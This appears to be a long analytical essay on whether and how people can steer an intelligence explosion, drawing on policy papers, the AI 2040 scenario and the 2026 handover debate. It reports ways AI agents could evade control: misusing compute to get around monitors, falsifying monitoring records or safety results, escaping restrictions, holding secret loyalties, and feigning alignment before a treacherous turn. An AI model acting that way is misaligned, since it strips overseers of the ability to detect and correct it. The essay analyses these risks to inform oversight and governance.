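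Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated environments that reward them for completing tasks, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore result in models that are somewhat less capable but worse behaved.

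Nearly every kind of slowdown has the problem of overhang, a stock of improvements that developers have but are not using. Suppose capability normally rises by one point a month, and a ceiling holds it at zero for six months while researchers keep finding better methods. When the ceiling is lifted, these methods let capability rise by three points a month until it returns to its old trend three months later. If the most dangerous stage is between five and eight points, the ceiling delays its start from five months to nearly eight, but the stage then lasts one month instead of three. People therefore have more time to prepare for the stage but less time to react during it.

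Larsen and colleagues still think a ceiling on perplexity would do more good than harm. Overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good, and lifting the limit gradually would reduce the problem. They would also limit the search for better pretraining algorithms, which is similar to the pause Christiano recommends. Besides loss, Kaplan would measure how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with Amodei's waiting period. This combination makes sense because a ceiling would limit how capable a new model's successor could be, which a wait alone would not do, and the wait would stop the model from starting work on that successor at once.

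### Computing power as a brake

However intelligent AI agents become, their experiments need chips and electricity. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, chips are easy to count, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Governments can also keep chips from particular buyers, which is harder to do with an algorithm because people can email it.

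People could limit the computing power available for self-improvement in several ways. A government could restrict chip sales, require a licence for very large training runs, or order a data centre to shut down. A developer could move some of its chips from capability research to safety research or to serving customers. All of these would slow self-improvement even if nobody understood how the AI systems worked.

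But people need to know what the chips are doing. Electricity use shows that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a two-day workshop of twenty experts, recommends that developers have reliable tools to detect AI agents that misuse computing power. For example, an agent might start an unapproved training run, or use computing power meant for experiments to look for ways around its monitors. Developers would also need a plan for restricting the agents' access when this happens and, if necessary, shutting them down.

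An agent could also tamper with the servers themselves. Clymer and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme while hiding its code from Iranian scientists. If agents can alter the records of what the chips are doing, the records will look normal even when the chips are doing something else. People would therefore have to measure how much computing power is used with equipment that the agents cannot reach.

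Cutting the computing power used for capability research slows progress less over time as algorithms improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who thinks much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently rather than from having more of it. Suppose researchers halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. A developer that cuts its capability research to a quarter of the computing power will be back where it started after sixteen months. If AI researchers shorten the halving time to two months, this will take only four months.

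Because running a model takes so much less computing power than training one, a ban on large training runs would leave developers with enough chips to run a huge workforce of AI researchers. A developer that moves chips to safety research can quickly move them back, which would cause a burst of progress in capability. Shutting down a developer's data centres will not stop thieves from running a stolen copy of its model. Limiting computing power is still probably the best emergency brake people have, but it would delay an intelligence explosion for longer if they also limited the search for better algorithms.

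### Using AI systems to make AI safer

In *AI for AI Safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the AI systems that make an intelligence explosion dangerous could also help people get through it. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable systems. In the other, they help people make AI safe, work out how dangerous the next step would be, and hold back when it would be too dangerous. Carlsmith wants the second loop to keep up with the first or restrain it. He hopes there will be a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to help enormously but not yet able to overpower people who have taken precautions.

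The developers would have to act first, because they decide what their agents work on. In Anthropic's experiment, agents did far better than two human researchers on a problem in supervising stronger models, which suggests that AI labour could already speed up some kinds of safety research. AI labour is most useful where people can score the results, and they cannot yet do that for questions such as whether a new model would stay honest if it had real power.

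In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that AI could also improve people's decisions. An AI forecaster with a good record might warn a regulator that the next model was likely to cross a danger threshold, in time for the regulator to act before training began. AI negotiators could search through thousands of possible agreements for one that every developer preferred to racing. An AI inspector could examine a company's secret records and report only whether the company had kept its promises. Even if these tools did nothing for alignment, they would help people steer by making human institutions faster and better informed.

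Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also recognise the main difficulty, which is that faster research may advance the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Suppose that, without AI, it would take eight years to reach a dangerous capability and ten years to learn how to make it safe. When the capability arrived, 80% of the safety work would be done. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, everything happens sooner but the share is still 80%. If it makes capability research ten times faster and safety research only five times faster, the share falls to 40%. To finish the safety work in time, people would have to speed it up at least 1.25 times as much as capability research.

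The ratio will probably favor capability over safety by default, because a more capable model earns money and an agent working on capability can usually tell from a test score whether an idea worked. But people can improve the ratio by giving safety research more computing power, preparing data and tests for it in advance, and building the most useful tools before the market would have. Amodei's 14-day wait changes the ratio directly, because the new model can work on safety during those days but not on capability.

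This kind of steering could also fail without anyone noticing. Clymer and colleagues warn that misaligned agents might falsify the results of important safety experiments or delay them by inserting bugs. If an agent did this while honestly improving capability, the ratio would be far worse than people believed. MIRI regards the whole approach as unsound for a similar reason. The risk is smallest for work that is much easier for people to check than to do, and for systems that developers have good reason to think are not scheming. If the sweet spot exists, it is probably limited to such work and systems, and nobody knows how long it would last.

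### Who would be steering

In all these proposals, a few people would do most of the steering. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei's own company is winning the race. Amodei partly agrees. He warns against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Altman and Brockman also say that society must decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, but they do not explain how it would decide.

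The worst case is that somebody uses control over AI to take over a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this risk. If AI systems can replace soldiers, officials and technicians, these people could no longer prevent a takeover by refusing to help.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to him, and armies and governments might then adopt those models without knowing about the loyalty. The loyalty could spread if the models helped build their successors. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military computers,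 and nobody else would have systems good enough to stop them.

A lasting coup of this kind would count as meaningful human influence, but only a few people would have it. More than eight billion others would experience the intelligence explosion much as the fatalist describes it, as something they could do nothing about.

Some ways of steering could make a coup easier. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. The pause may well be sensible, but if a developer keeps using a model that nobody else can use, the gap between insiders and everyone else grows. Rules that slow down the whole process, including the developer's internal use of its models, widen this gap less than rules that only delay public release. A government that can block dangerous training runs could also block a critic's run and allow a supporter's.

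Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders inspect the models for secret loyalties. They also recommend that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies, and that armies buy AI from more than one supplier. Each measure makes it harder for one person to steer alone. The measures may also make steering slower, because more people have to agree, but some delay is reasonable to accept in order to avoid depending on the good intentions of whoever is in charge.

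### What steering requires

People cannot put most of these measures in place at the last moment. Clymer and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that most safety practices would take more than two years to prepare. For people to steer an intelligence explosion while it is under way, the following conditions have to hold:

1. **They find out in time.** The most important changes may happen inside a developer months before the public sees a new model. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, government institutes in the United States and Britain tested models only before outside release and had no way to track the systems that developers used internally.
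2. **They understand what they find.** People have to know which change of course would help, or they will only be adding noise. Developers need to understand for themselves how their systems are trained and tested, and should not let AI judge the evidence for its own safety without very good reason to trust it.
3. **Somebody can act before the next generation arrives.** A legal power to stop a training run is of little use if a decision takes three months and a generation takes one.
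4. **The brake works.** The AI systems must be unable to evade it, and nobody else can be running a stolen copy.
5. **Other developers do not cancel the effect.** They have to accept similar limits or be too far behind to overtake during the delay.
6. **People use the time they gain.** A wait in which nobody tests the model or improves the safeguards postpones the danger without reducing it.
7. **The people in charge answer to others.** Steering can work without this, but it would then serve whoever had control, and everyone else would have to hope that they chose well.

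## The view that slow institutions and markets keep people in charge

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI changes the world only when people put it to use, a slow process that gives them many chances to decide how. Plans for steering an intelligence explosion mostly assume instead that what happens inside a developer decides what happens to everyone else. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even a rapid rise in capability would not quickly turn into power over the world, so people would not have to choose between stopping an intelligence explosion and losing control.

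### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that doing so doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be important, since they also include electricity and the internet in this category. They expected AI's transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades.

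This timescale comes from a distinction between methods, applications and adoption. A method is a technique that makes AI more capable. An application is a product that uses the method, and adoption is when people and organisations start using the product and rearrange their work around it. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models are the method, AI code editors are an application, and the early adopters are individuals who make simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model does little to speed up the later stages.

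In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of slow adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

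These figures are now old, and the one about ChatGPT also shows that adoption can speed up quickly. Use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. So at least part of the delay came from a menu that most people ignored, which OpenAI could remove with a single update. Air traffic control is a better example of a lasting barrier. It still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the problems caused by not modernising it have become obvious.

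### Intelligence and power

A system can be very intelligent without being powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor use "power" to mean the ability to change one's environment, and they think much of what limits an AI system's power lies outside the system. An AI that designs an excellent drug still needs a laboratory, patients for a trial and a regulator's approval, and it can't get these by redesigning itself. The 2025 essay hardly discusses RSI because Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect RSI to lead to superintelligence. In their view, better technical design cannot remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems.

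They also argue that people's abilities depend more on their tools, including AI, than on their biology. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, objected that humans are unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible, because evolution never selected them for forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they were not talking about biological limits. They think much of the error in political forecasts cannot be removed with the available data, so a good team with simple software can already do nearly as well as possible.

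If they are right, an AI could not plan a takeover with more foresight than any human team has. But it might not need more, because a hundred thousand copies of a system only as good as the best human forecasters could follow every market and ministry at once, which no human team can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control even if alignment fails, by using methods that engineers already apply to other unreliable systems, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving a program access only to what its task requires. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of supervision. Their 2025 essay said that control without alignment did not seem "particularly hard". The agents that escaped their restrictions inside OpenAI in 2026 count against this, since few organisations should be better at restricting what AI agents can reach. Better-designed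 restrictions might have stopped them, but control is evidently harder in practice than the essay suggested.

### What changed by November 2026

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) groups people by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Technological determinists, who think that everything depends on how fast capability rises, take only the potential seriously. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics. People who want technology to fit existing institutions take only the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and they have founded a research organisation,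 STABL, to work on the implications.

Narayanan and Kapoor still think that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast society does. Calling AI "transformative" is also close to their earlier view, since the 2025 essay had already compared AI to electricity. Their position on recursive self-improvement (RSI) has changed more. In 2025, they thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to it and that outside obstacles would limit its effects anyway, though they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it.

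They now plan to test regularly how close it is, to give people an early warning. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they write that if the obstacles to fully automated research turn out to be easy to remove, we should expect "dramatic returns" to AI progress. Experiments could now refute a claim that they used to defend mainly with a general argument about outside limits.

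Kapoor and colleagues have also become more demanding about institutions. They value institutions as a source of stability but say that these need serious reform. They want the management of AI's risks to centre on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, with alignment as only one part of the defence.

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where superintelligence might discover drugs very quickly but clinical trials would still take years. They treat this as a reason to ask whether trials could be faster. That is sensible for medicine, but they also expect slow procedures to give people time to react. Reform is therefore difficult, because it would have to speed up the approval of useful things without making dangerous ones easier to approve. Meanwhile, competition might remove the slow steps without anyone deciding whether they were useful.

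### Bottlenecks in science and the economy

If bottlenecks matter as much as Kapoor and colleagues think, speeding up one stage of a process should overload the next. Something like this seems to be happening in science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science* (2026). The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

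Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Laboratory robots can do some chemistry, but experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Among scientists who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

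Someone who works 40 hours a week and saves seven of them can do about a fifth more work, which is useful but far from a tenfold acceleration. Even that may be an overestimate, because the scientists judged their own savings and came from online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI.

Science can speed up even while its backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and tests all ten. If AI raises the number of ideas to twenty and tests to twelve, the backlog grows by eight ideas a month, even though the laboratory is testing 20% more ideas than before.

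The effect on the wider economy is also modest so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. At that rate, it would double in about 33 years. This modest growth fits the expectation that rapid gains in capability reach the economy slowly. It is much weaker evidence about what AI can do, because a model could prove a famous theorem without measurably raising output per hour.

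### Research that needs few adopters

Slow adoption probably delays AI research less than any other activity. The research happens inside a few companies whose employees build the tools, use them first and can reorganise their work without waiting for other institutions. Anthropic, for example, already leaves most of its coding to Claude. AI capabilities could therefore rise a long way while most of the economy was still learning to use last year's models. Institutions would then have to deal with superintelligence before they had adapted to much weaker systems.

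Kapoor and Narayanan answer that AI research has its own bottlenecks, such as computing power, data from real-world experiments, and perhaps others that nobody has noticed because they are not yet slowing anything down. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much a whole process speeds up when part of it does. If agents do a share *p* of the work a hundred times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/100) times as fast.

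When agents do half the work, the whole process goes about twice as fast. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that even a hundredfold speedup of some parts would make only a small difference overall if hard bottlenecks remained. But when agents do 95% of the work, the process goes about 17 times as fast, and at 99%, about 50 times. Under this law, bottlenecks slow an intelligence explosion a great deal only if a substantial part of the research stays hard to automate.

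Even if AI research did accelerate beyond human control, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the resulting system would have little power until people gave it some. This is fairly convincing for uses that need an organisation's cooperation, but less so for attacks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to slowly adopt AI. The same would be true of a misaligned AI that broke into computers, or of a small group that used AI to seize power.

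Slow institutions are a disadvantage in such cases. A hospital has to fund, buy and install better security and train its staff, while the attacker only has to run a program. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, which is one reason they want governments to invest heavily in resilience.

They are optimistic because defenders have adapted before. Automated tools have been better than unaided people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone can download them, but they are used mainly for defence. Before defences improved, though, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society recovered partly because it had time to. In an intelligence explosion, new kinds of attack might arrive before defenders had dealt with the previous ones.

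### Mathematics and open-ended research

How far AI could advance ahead of institutions depends partly on whether agents can do the parts of AI research that nobody can score automatically. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

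The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions similar to those the researchers had taken. But they rejected their own best ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing the research. The papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections. Six days was a demanding limit for questions the original researchers had worked on for months. But time wasn't the main problem, because both agents stopped early with more than half of their credit unspent.

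Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. An earlier test by the same project went better for the agent. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes how an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, needing human help only once, when it lost track of some login details. The task is routine, but it involves getting through an institution's procedures. Paperwork that slows people down because it is tedious may not slow an agent much.

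AI has gone much further in mathematics, where answers can be checked. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, a success rate of roughly 9%. Such a rate can be useful because software can check proofs written in a formal language, so experts don't have to read thousands of long arguments to find the good ones. OpenAI's models also found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and a machine-checkable version was ready the next day. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

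This record is consistent with the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe, but it makes the gap less reassuring. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on early conclusions and could not use criticism well. The results in mathematics support the second explanation, because models that can prove long-standing conjectures do not lack ideas. They may mainly need a reliable signal that an idea has failed, which developers can provide wherever they can score attempts at a research question.

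Much of AI research already has such scores. Kapoor and Narayanan note that agents have been good at making existing systems faster and more efficient, because anyone can measure the result. They doubt that such work alone would produce an intelligence explosion, and the two rejected papers are some evidence for their view. If agents remained worse at research that needs judgement, people would stay involved in it, but agents would also help capability work more than safety work, which is harder to score.

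## Handing control to AI by choice or losing it by drift

Slow institutions keep people in charge only while people run them, and people might stop running them even if no AI overpowers anyone. They could deliberately hand control to AI because they expect it to govern better. They could also lose control gradually by handing AI one task after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer change society's direction.

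### Replacement and handover

Handover became a public controversy in the autumn of 2026, and much of the debate was about *Against Against Handover*, an essay Scott Alexander published in October. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander separates two views that critics tend to confuse. Successionists think AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AI in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and says almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism.

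Successionism has some defenders. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that humans are a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. Elon Musk has described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader", although he first took an interest in AI to oppose the successionism of Google's co-founder Larry Page.

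Teslo, a scientist and writer, says there is little she can say to people who welcome human extinction, but their argument has some weak steps. Even if evolution did lead to people who build AI, it does not follow that people exist for that purpose. The argument also requires AI successors to have lives worth living, and nobody knows whether an AI system can be conscious. If they did have such lives, that would be a reason to want them to exist, but not to want people to disappear.

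### Alexander's five versions

The usual argument for handover starts with self-driving cars. If statistics show that they are safer than human drivers, people should drive less, and the same reasoning might apply to medicine, disaster prevention and eventually government. Alexander compares government to a service that could be automated. If a government exists to provide safe streets, fair courts and peace, people should care how well it does so, not whether the officials are human.

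Parekh lists Alexander's five versions of handover as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Kemalist" presumably refers to the Turkish army officers who saw themselves as guardians of Kemal Atatürk's republic and removed several elected governments. Such an AI would leave politics to people but step in if they broke the most basic rules. President Claude suggests an AI in an office that a person now holds, and Parliament of Angels suggests power divided among several AI systems. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud.

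In the version called God, people build a godlike AI, become convinced that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version. It is much harder to defend than the Kemalist version, in which people would still decide nearly everything that elections decide today.

The comparison with a service works well where people agree about what they want, such as clean water, but less well where they disagree. An AI could calculate how each tax rate would affect growth and poverty, but people who weigh the two differently would still want different rates. The AI might find a fair compromise, but people who settle such a question themselves can also change their decision later.

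### The handover in *AI 2040*

The most detailed plan for a handover is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. Kokotajlo thinks people will more likely than not lose control if the present race continues, according to a summary of an interview with him, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

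The plan goes roughly as follows:

1. In 2029, the United States and China agree not to race. Developers publish all their AI research, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.
2. In the early 2030s, the two countries raise a shared limit on capability at the same rate.
3. In the mid-2030s, they pause at AI about as capable as the greatest human experts. They keep it in heavily guarded data centres and put it to work on alignment, among other problems.
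4. Around 2040, when people are very certain that the AI systems are fully aligned, they hand over part of the government.

Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes the handover in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The AI systems get what he calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, and people keep the "policy layer". This arrangement is much closer to the Kemalist AI than to God. The American president and the leader of China still make the day-to-day decisions, but aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to cooperate with a coup attempt or a launch ordered for no reason.

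The reason to hand over any control is that the pause would not last forever. Alexander notes that the main treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons held for decades but lapsed in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The scenario also assumes that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, which a government could use to develop dangerous AI in secret over a decade or more. During the pause, people could still start a nuclear war or release an engineered virus. Alexander regards these as problems of "misaligned humans" that aligned AI could prevent if it had the final say.

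Whether to hand over control now or wait therefore depends on the risk of a catastrophe in the meantime and the risk that the AI put in charge is badly aligned. Suppose that while people keep the final say, there is a 0.5% chance each year of a permanent catastrophe from war or a similar cause. Ten years of waiting then carries a risk of about 4.9%. If an immediate handover has a 5% chance of putting a badly aligned AI in charge, and ten more years of research would reduce this to 1%, the total risk from waiting is about 5.8%, so handing over now is slightly safer. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is only 0.2%, the total risk from waiting is about 3%, so waiting is safer. Nobody knows the real numbers. The calculation also assumes that a successful handover removes the other dangers, and it gives no value to self-government.

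In *AI 2040*, people hand control to AI before superintelligence exists. They would be trusting systems of roughly human ability that they had studied for years, which is much easier to justify than trusting something far more capable than people. But those systems would then have a large say in when the intelligence explosion happens. In the scenario, they start it soon after the handover. Alexander says this timing is only for the sake of the story, and that if the systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should wait until then. So even in this careful plan, people would delay the intelligence explosion by ten years and then let AI judge when it was safe to begin.

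The AI systems would also need good judgement about what matters. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's writers said people should mostly be handing off to AI by that stage. The writer admitted that making AI competent enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about this more carefully.

### Teslo on consent and resignation

Teslo's essay opens with a remark by someone who builds AI at one of the big companies. He expected humanity to end up permanently ruled by an AI, a benevolent one if people were lucky. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he believed nobody could stop it now. He still thought this much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and had already learned that this view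 was not unusual there.

She objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under it, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts that comfortable people whose work nobody needs would be much use to one another. To her, the promised utopia looks "much closer to a kind of dystopia".

The employee assumes superintelligence will be built, but treats what to do afterwards as a choice. If people can still decide not to build it, he has other options and his argument for a handover fails. His fatalism may itself be part of the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes Teslo as saying that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. Those people would presumably welcome a law that bound every developer.

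Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them, hold some version of handoverism. The estimate is based on conversations, not a survey, and includes both people who are resigned to handing over control and people who are enthusiastic about it. It fits Ball's impression of a "silent consensus" in the industry, although Mowshowitz notes that the alignment researcher Jan Leike has denied and disavowed any such consensus.

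### The dispute over Anthropic's position

Sources told Mills (2026), for *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that people inside Anthropic commonly think humanity should give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. An old company slide that came out in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills also reports that Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that people will really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024, Amodei suggested that AI might one day lead research teams and give orders to human scientists, and that in one possible economy AI systems might distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people.

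Amodei has also said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. After the article appeared, Amodei publicly denied that he or Anthropic supports a handover. Mowshowitz thinks this matches Amodei's earlier public statements and doubts that Anthropic fully approved the 2023 slide.

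Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh mentions one of these leaders, co-founder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Another critic, CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead for alignment research, and then finish the intelligence explosion and gamble on a pivotal act, a single move meant to put the world on a safer course for good. This is an outsider's guess about motives, and CA23 thinks Anthropic's lead would probably be less than a month.

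Part of this dispute comes from using one word for very different things. Mowshowitz makes a similar point when he objects that everyone who uses a coding agent already gives AI some power to decide. A hospital that lets AI decide on emergency treatment can withdraw the permission next week if patients do badly. An AI that distributes an economy's income would be much harder to remove, because people who wanted to remove it would depend on it for their living.

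The companies' statements are also a poor guide to what will happen. Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, have spoken against surrendering human agency, but they compete with Anthropic. Mills also reports that some AI leaders worry that talk of handover is adding to a public backlash. A developer could sincerely oppose a handover and still build systems that leave people with little to decide.

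### Whether opponents have an alternative

Mowshowitz does not want a handover to AI, but he argues that every alternative except not building superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies know that a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better solution, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope to work something out later.

Human control over superintelligence might be unstable. If only one person or government controlled it, they would be a dictator. If many did, those who let their AI systems act without waiting for approval would usually beat those who checked every decision. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, says that it is easy to oppose handing control to AI in principle, but that organisations end up ceding more and more control to it whatever their original goal.

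OpenAI's Boaz Barak has written a post proposing an alternative, in which people stay in control with the help of AI that monitors other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises the post but points out that the plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

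This objection is strong, but it applies to Mowshowitz's own exception too. A ban on superintelligence would need inspectors and willing governments for as long as somebody could build it, and the cost of building it would probably keep falling. People would therefore have to keep choosing not to build it, perhaps for centuries. The ceiling that OpenAI proposes and the pause in *AI 2040* are temporary forms of the same choice. They could also fail, but a plan that lasts only fifteen years is still useful if people learn enough in that time to make a better one.

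### Whether a handover is an act of influence

Choosing to hand control to AI could be the most influential thing people ever did, because the effects would be enormous and might last longer than any law. The choice would pass the test of direction if people had good reason to expect to approve of how the AI governed, even though they could not predict its decisions. But only the people who made the choice would have this influence. Someone born twenty years later would have no part in it and perhaps no way to change it.

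People might instead give AI the final say out of resignation, because they believe it would take over anyway. Their agreement changes nothing if they are right, but if they are wrong, they have given up influence they could have kept.

A reversible handover would be less dangerous, but reversibility conflicts with the purpose of handing over control. An AI that controls the missiles can prevent a coup because no human can override it. If a president could take the missiles back by signing an order, a general who had arrested the president could do the same. One compromise would be to make reversal slow, for example by requiring two referendums five years apart. A usurper would find that hard to arrange, though not impossible with control of the media. People would still have to trust the AI to return control. They would also need to keep practising government and military command, because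 after forty years without doing either, they might be unable to govern themselves even if they had the right to.

To make an informed choice, people would need evidence that the AI was aligned. Ordinary tests would provide little, because an AI planning what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would behave well until it was handed control. People would need to understand its goals directly, or have the kind of proof that *AI 2040* presents as a hope.

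They would also have to decide whether they wanted an AI that shared their values or one that might improve on them. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues that if people hand over control, they should choose an AI that philosophises carefully and acts on its conclusions, even when these differ greatly from current practice. Otherwise, the AI might lock in today's moral beliefs. The worry is reasonable, since handing control in 1750 to an AI that faithfully shared its makers' views might have made slavery permanent. But if an AI in 1750 had concluded that slavery was wrong, many of its owners would have called it misaligned. People today could have the same trouble telling a moral discovery from a malfunction. One reader replied to Forethought that a mind that has never faced real pain or the possibility of extinction cannot be trusted to reason about morality.

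An AI could govern well without having any right to govern. Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the public, so if a few companies arranged one today, they would be acting against most people's wishes. A worldwide vote would be better, but the majority would still be deciding for everyone who voted against it and everyone not yet born. Constitutions also bind later generations, which is one reason most of them can be amended. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. This is a strong argument against a permanent handover, but a much weaker one against a handover that people could undo.

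### Handing over piece by piece

An AI company could hand over control of its research to AI without ever deciding to. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warns about this in a 2026 report that Mowshowitz summarises. Apollo wants governments to see much more of what happens inside AI companies, through reports on how much of the research process the companies have automated.

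Suppose a manager at an AI developer has to approve every experiment the company's agents propose. In the first year, the manager rejects one in five. The proposals improve, so in the second year the manager rejects one in fifty. By the third year, the approval step only delays good experiments by a day, so the company sensibly drops it. Meanwhile, another team has stopped reading the code, and a third lets the agents choose which results to report. Each team can point to the agents' good record, and each assumes that someone else is still checking their work.

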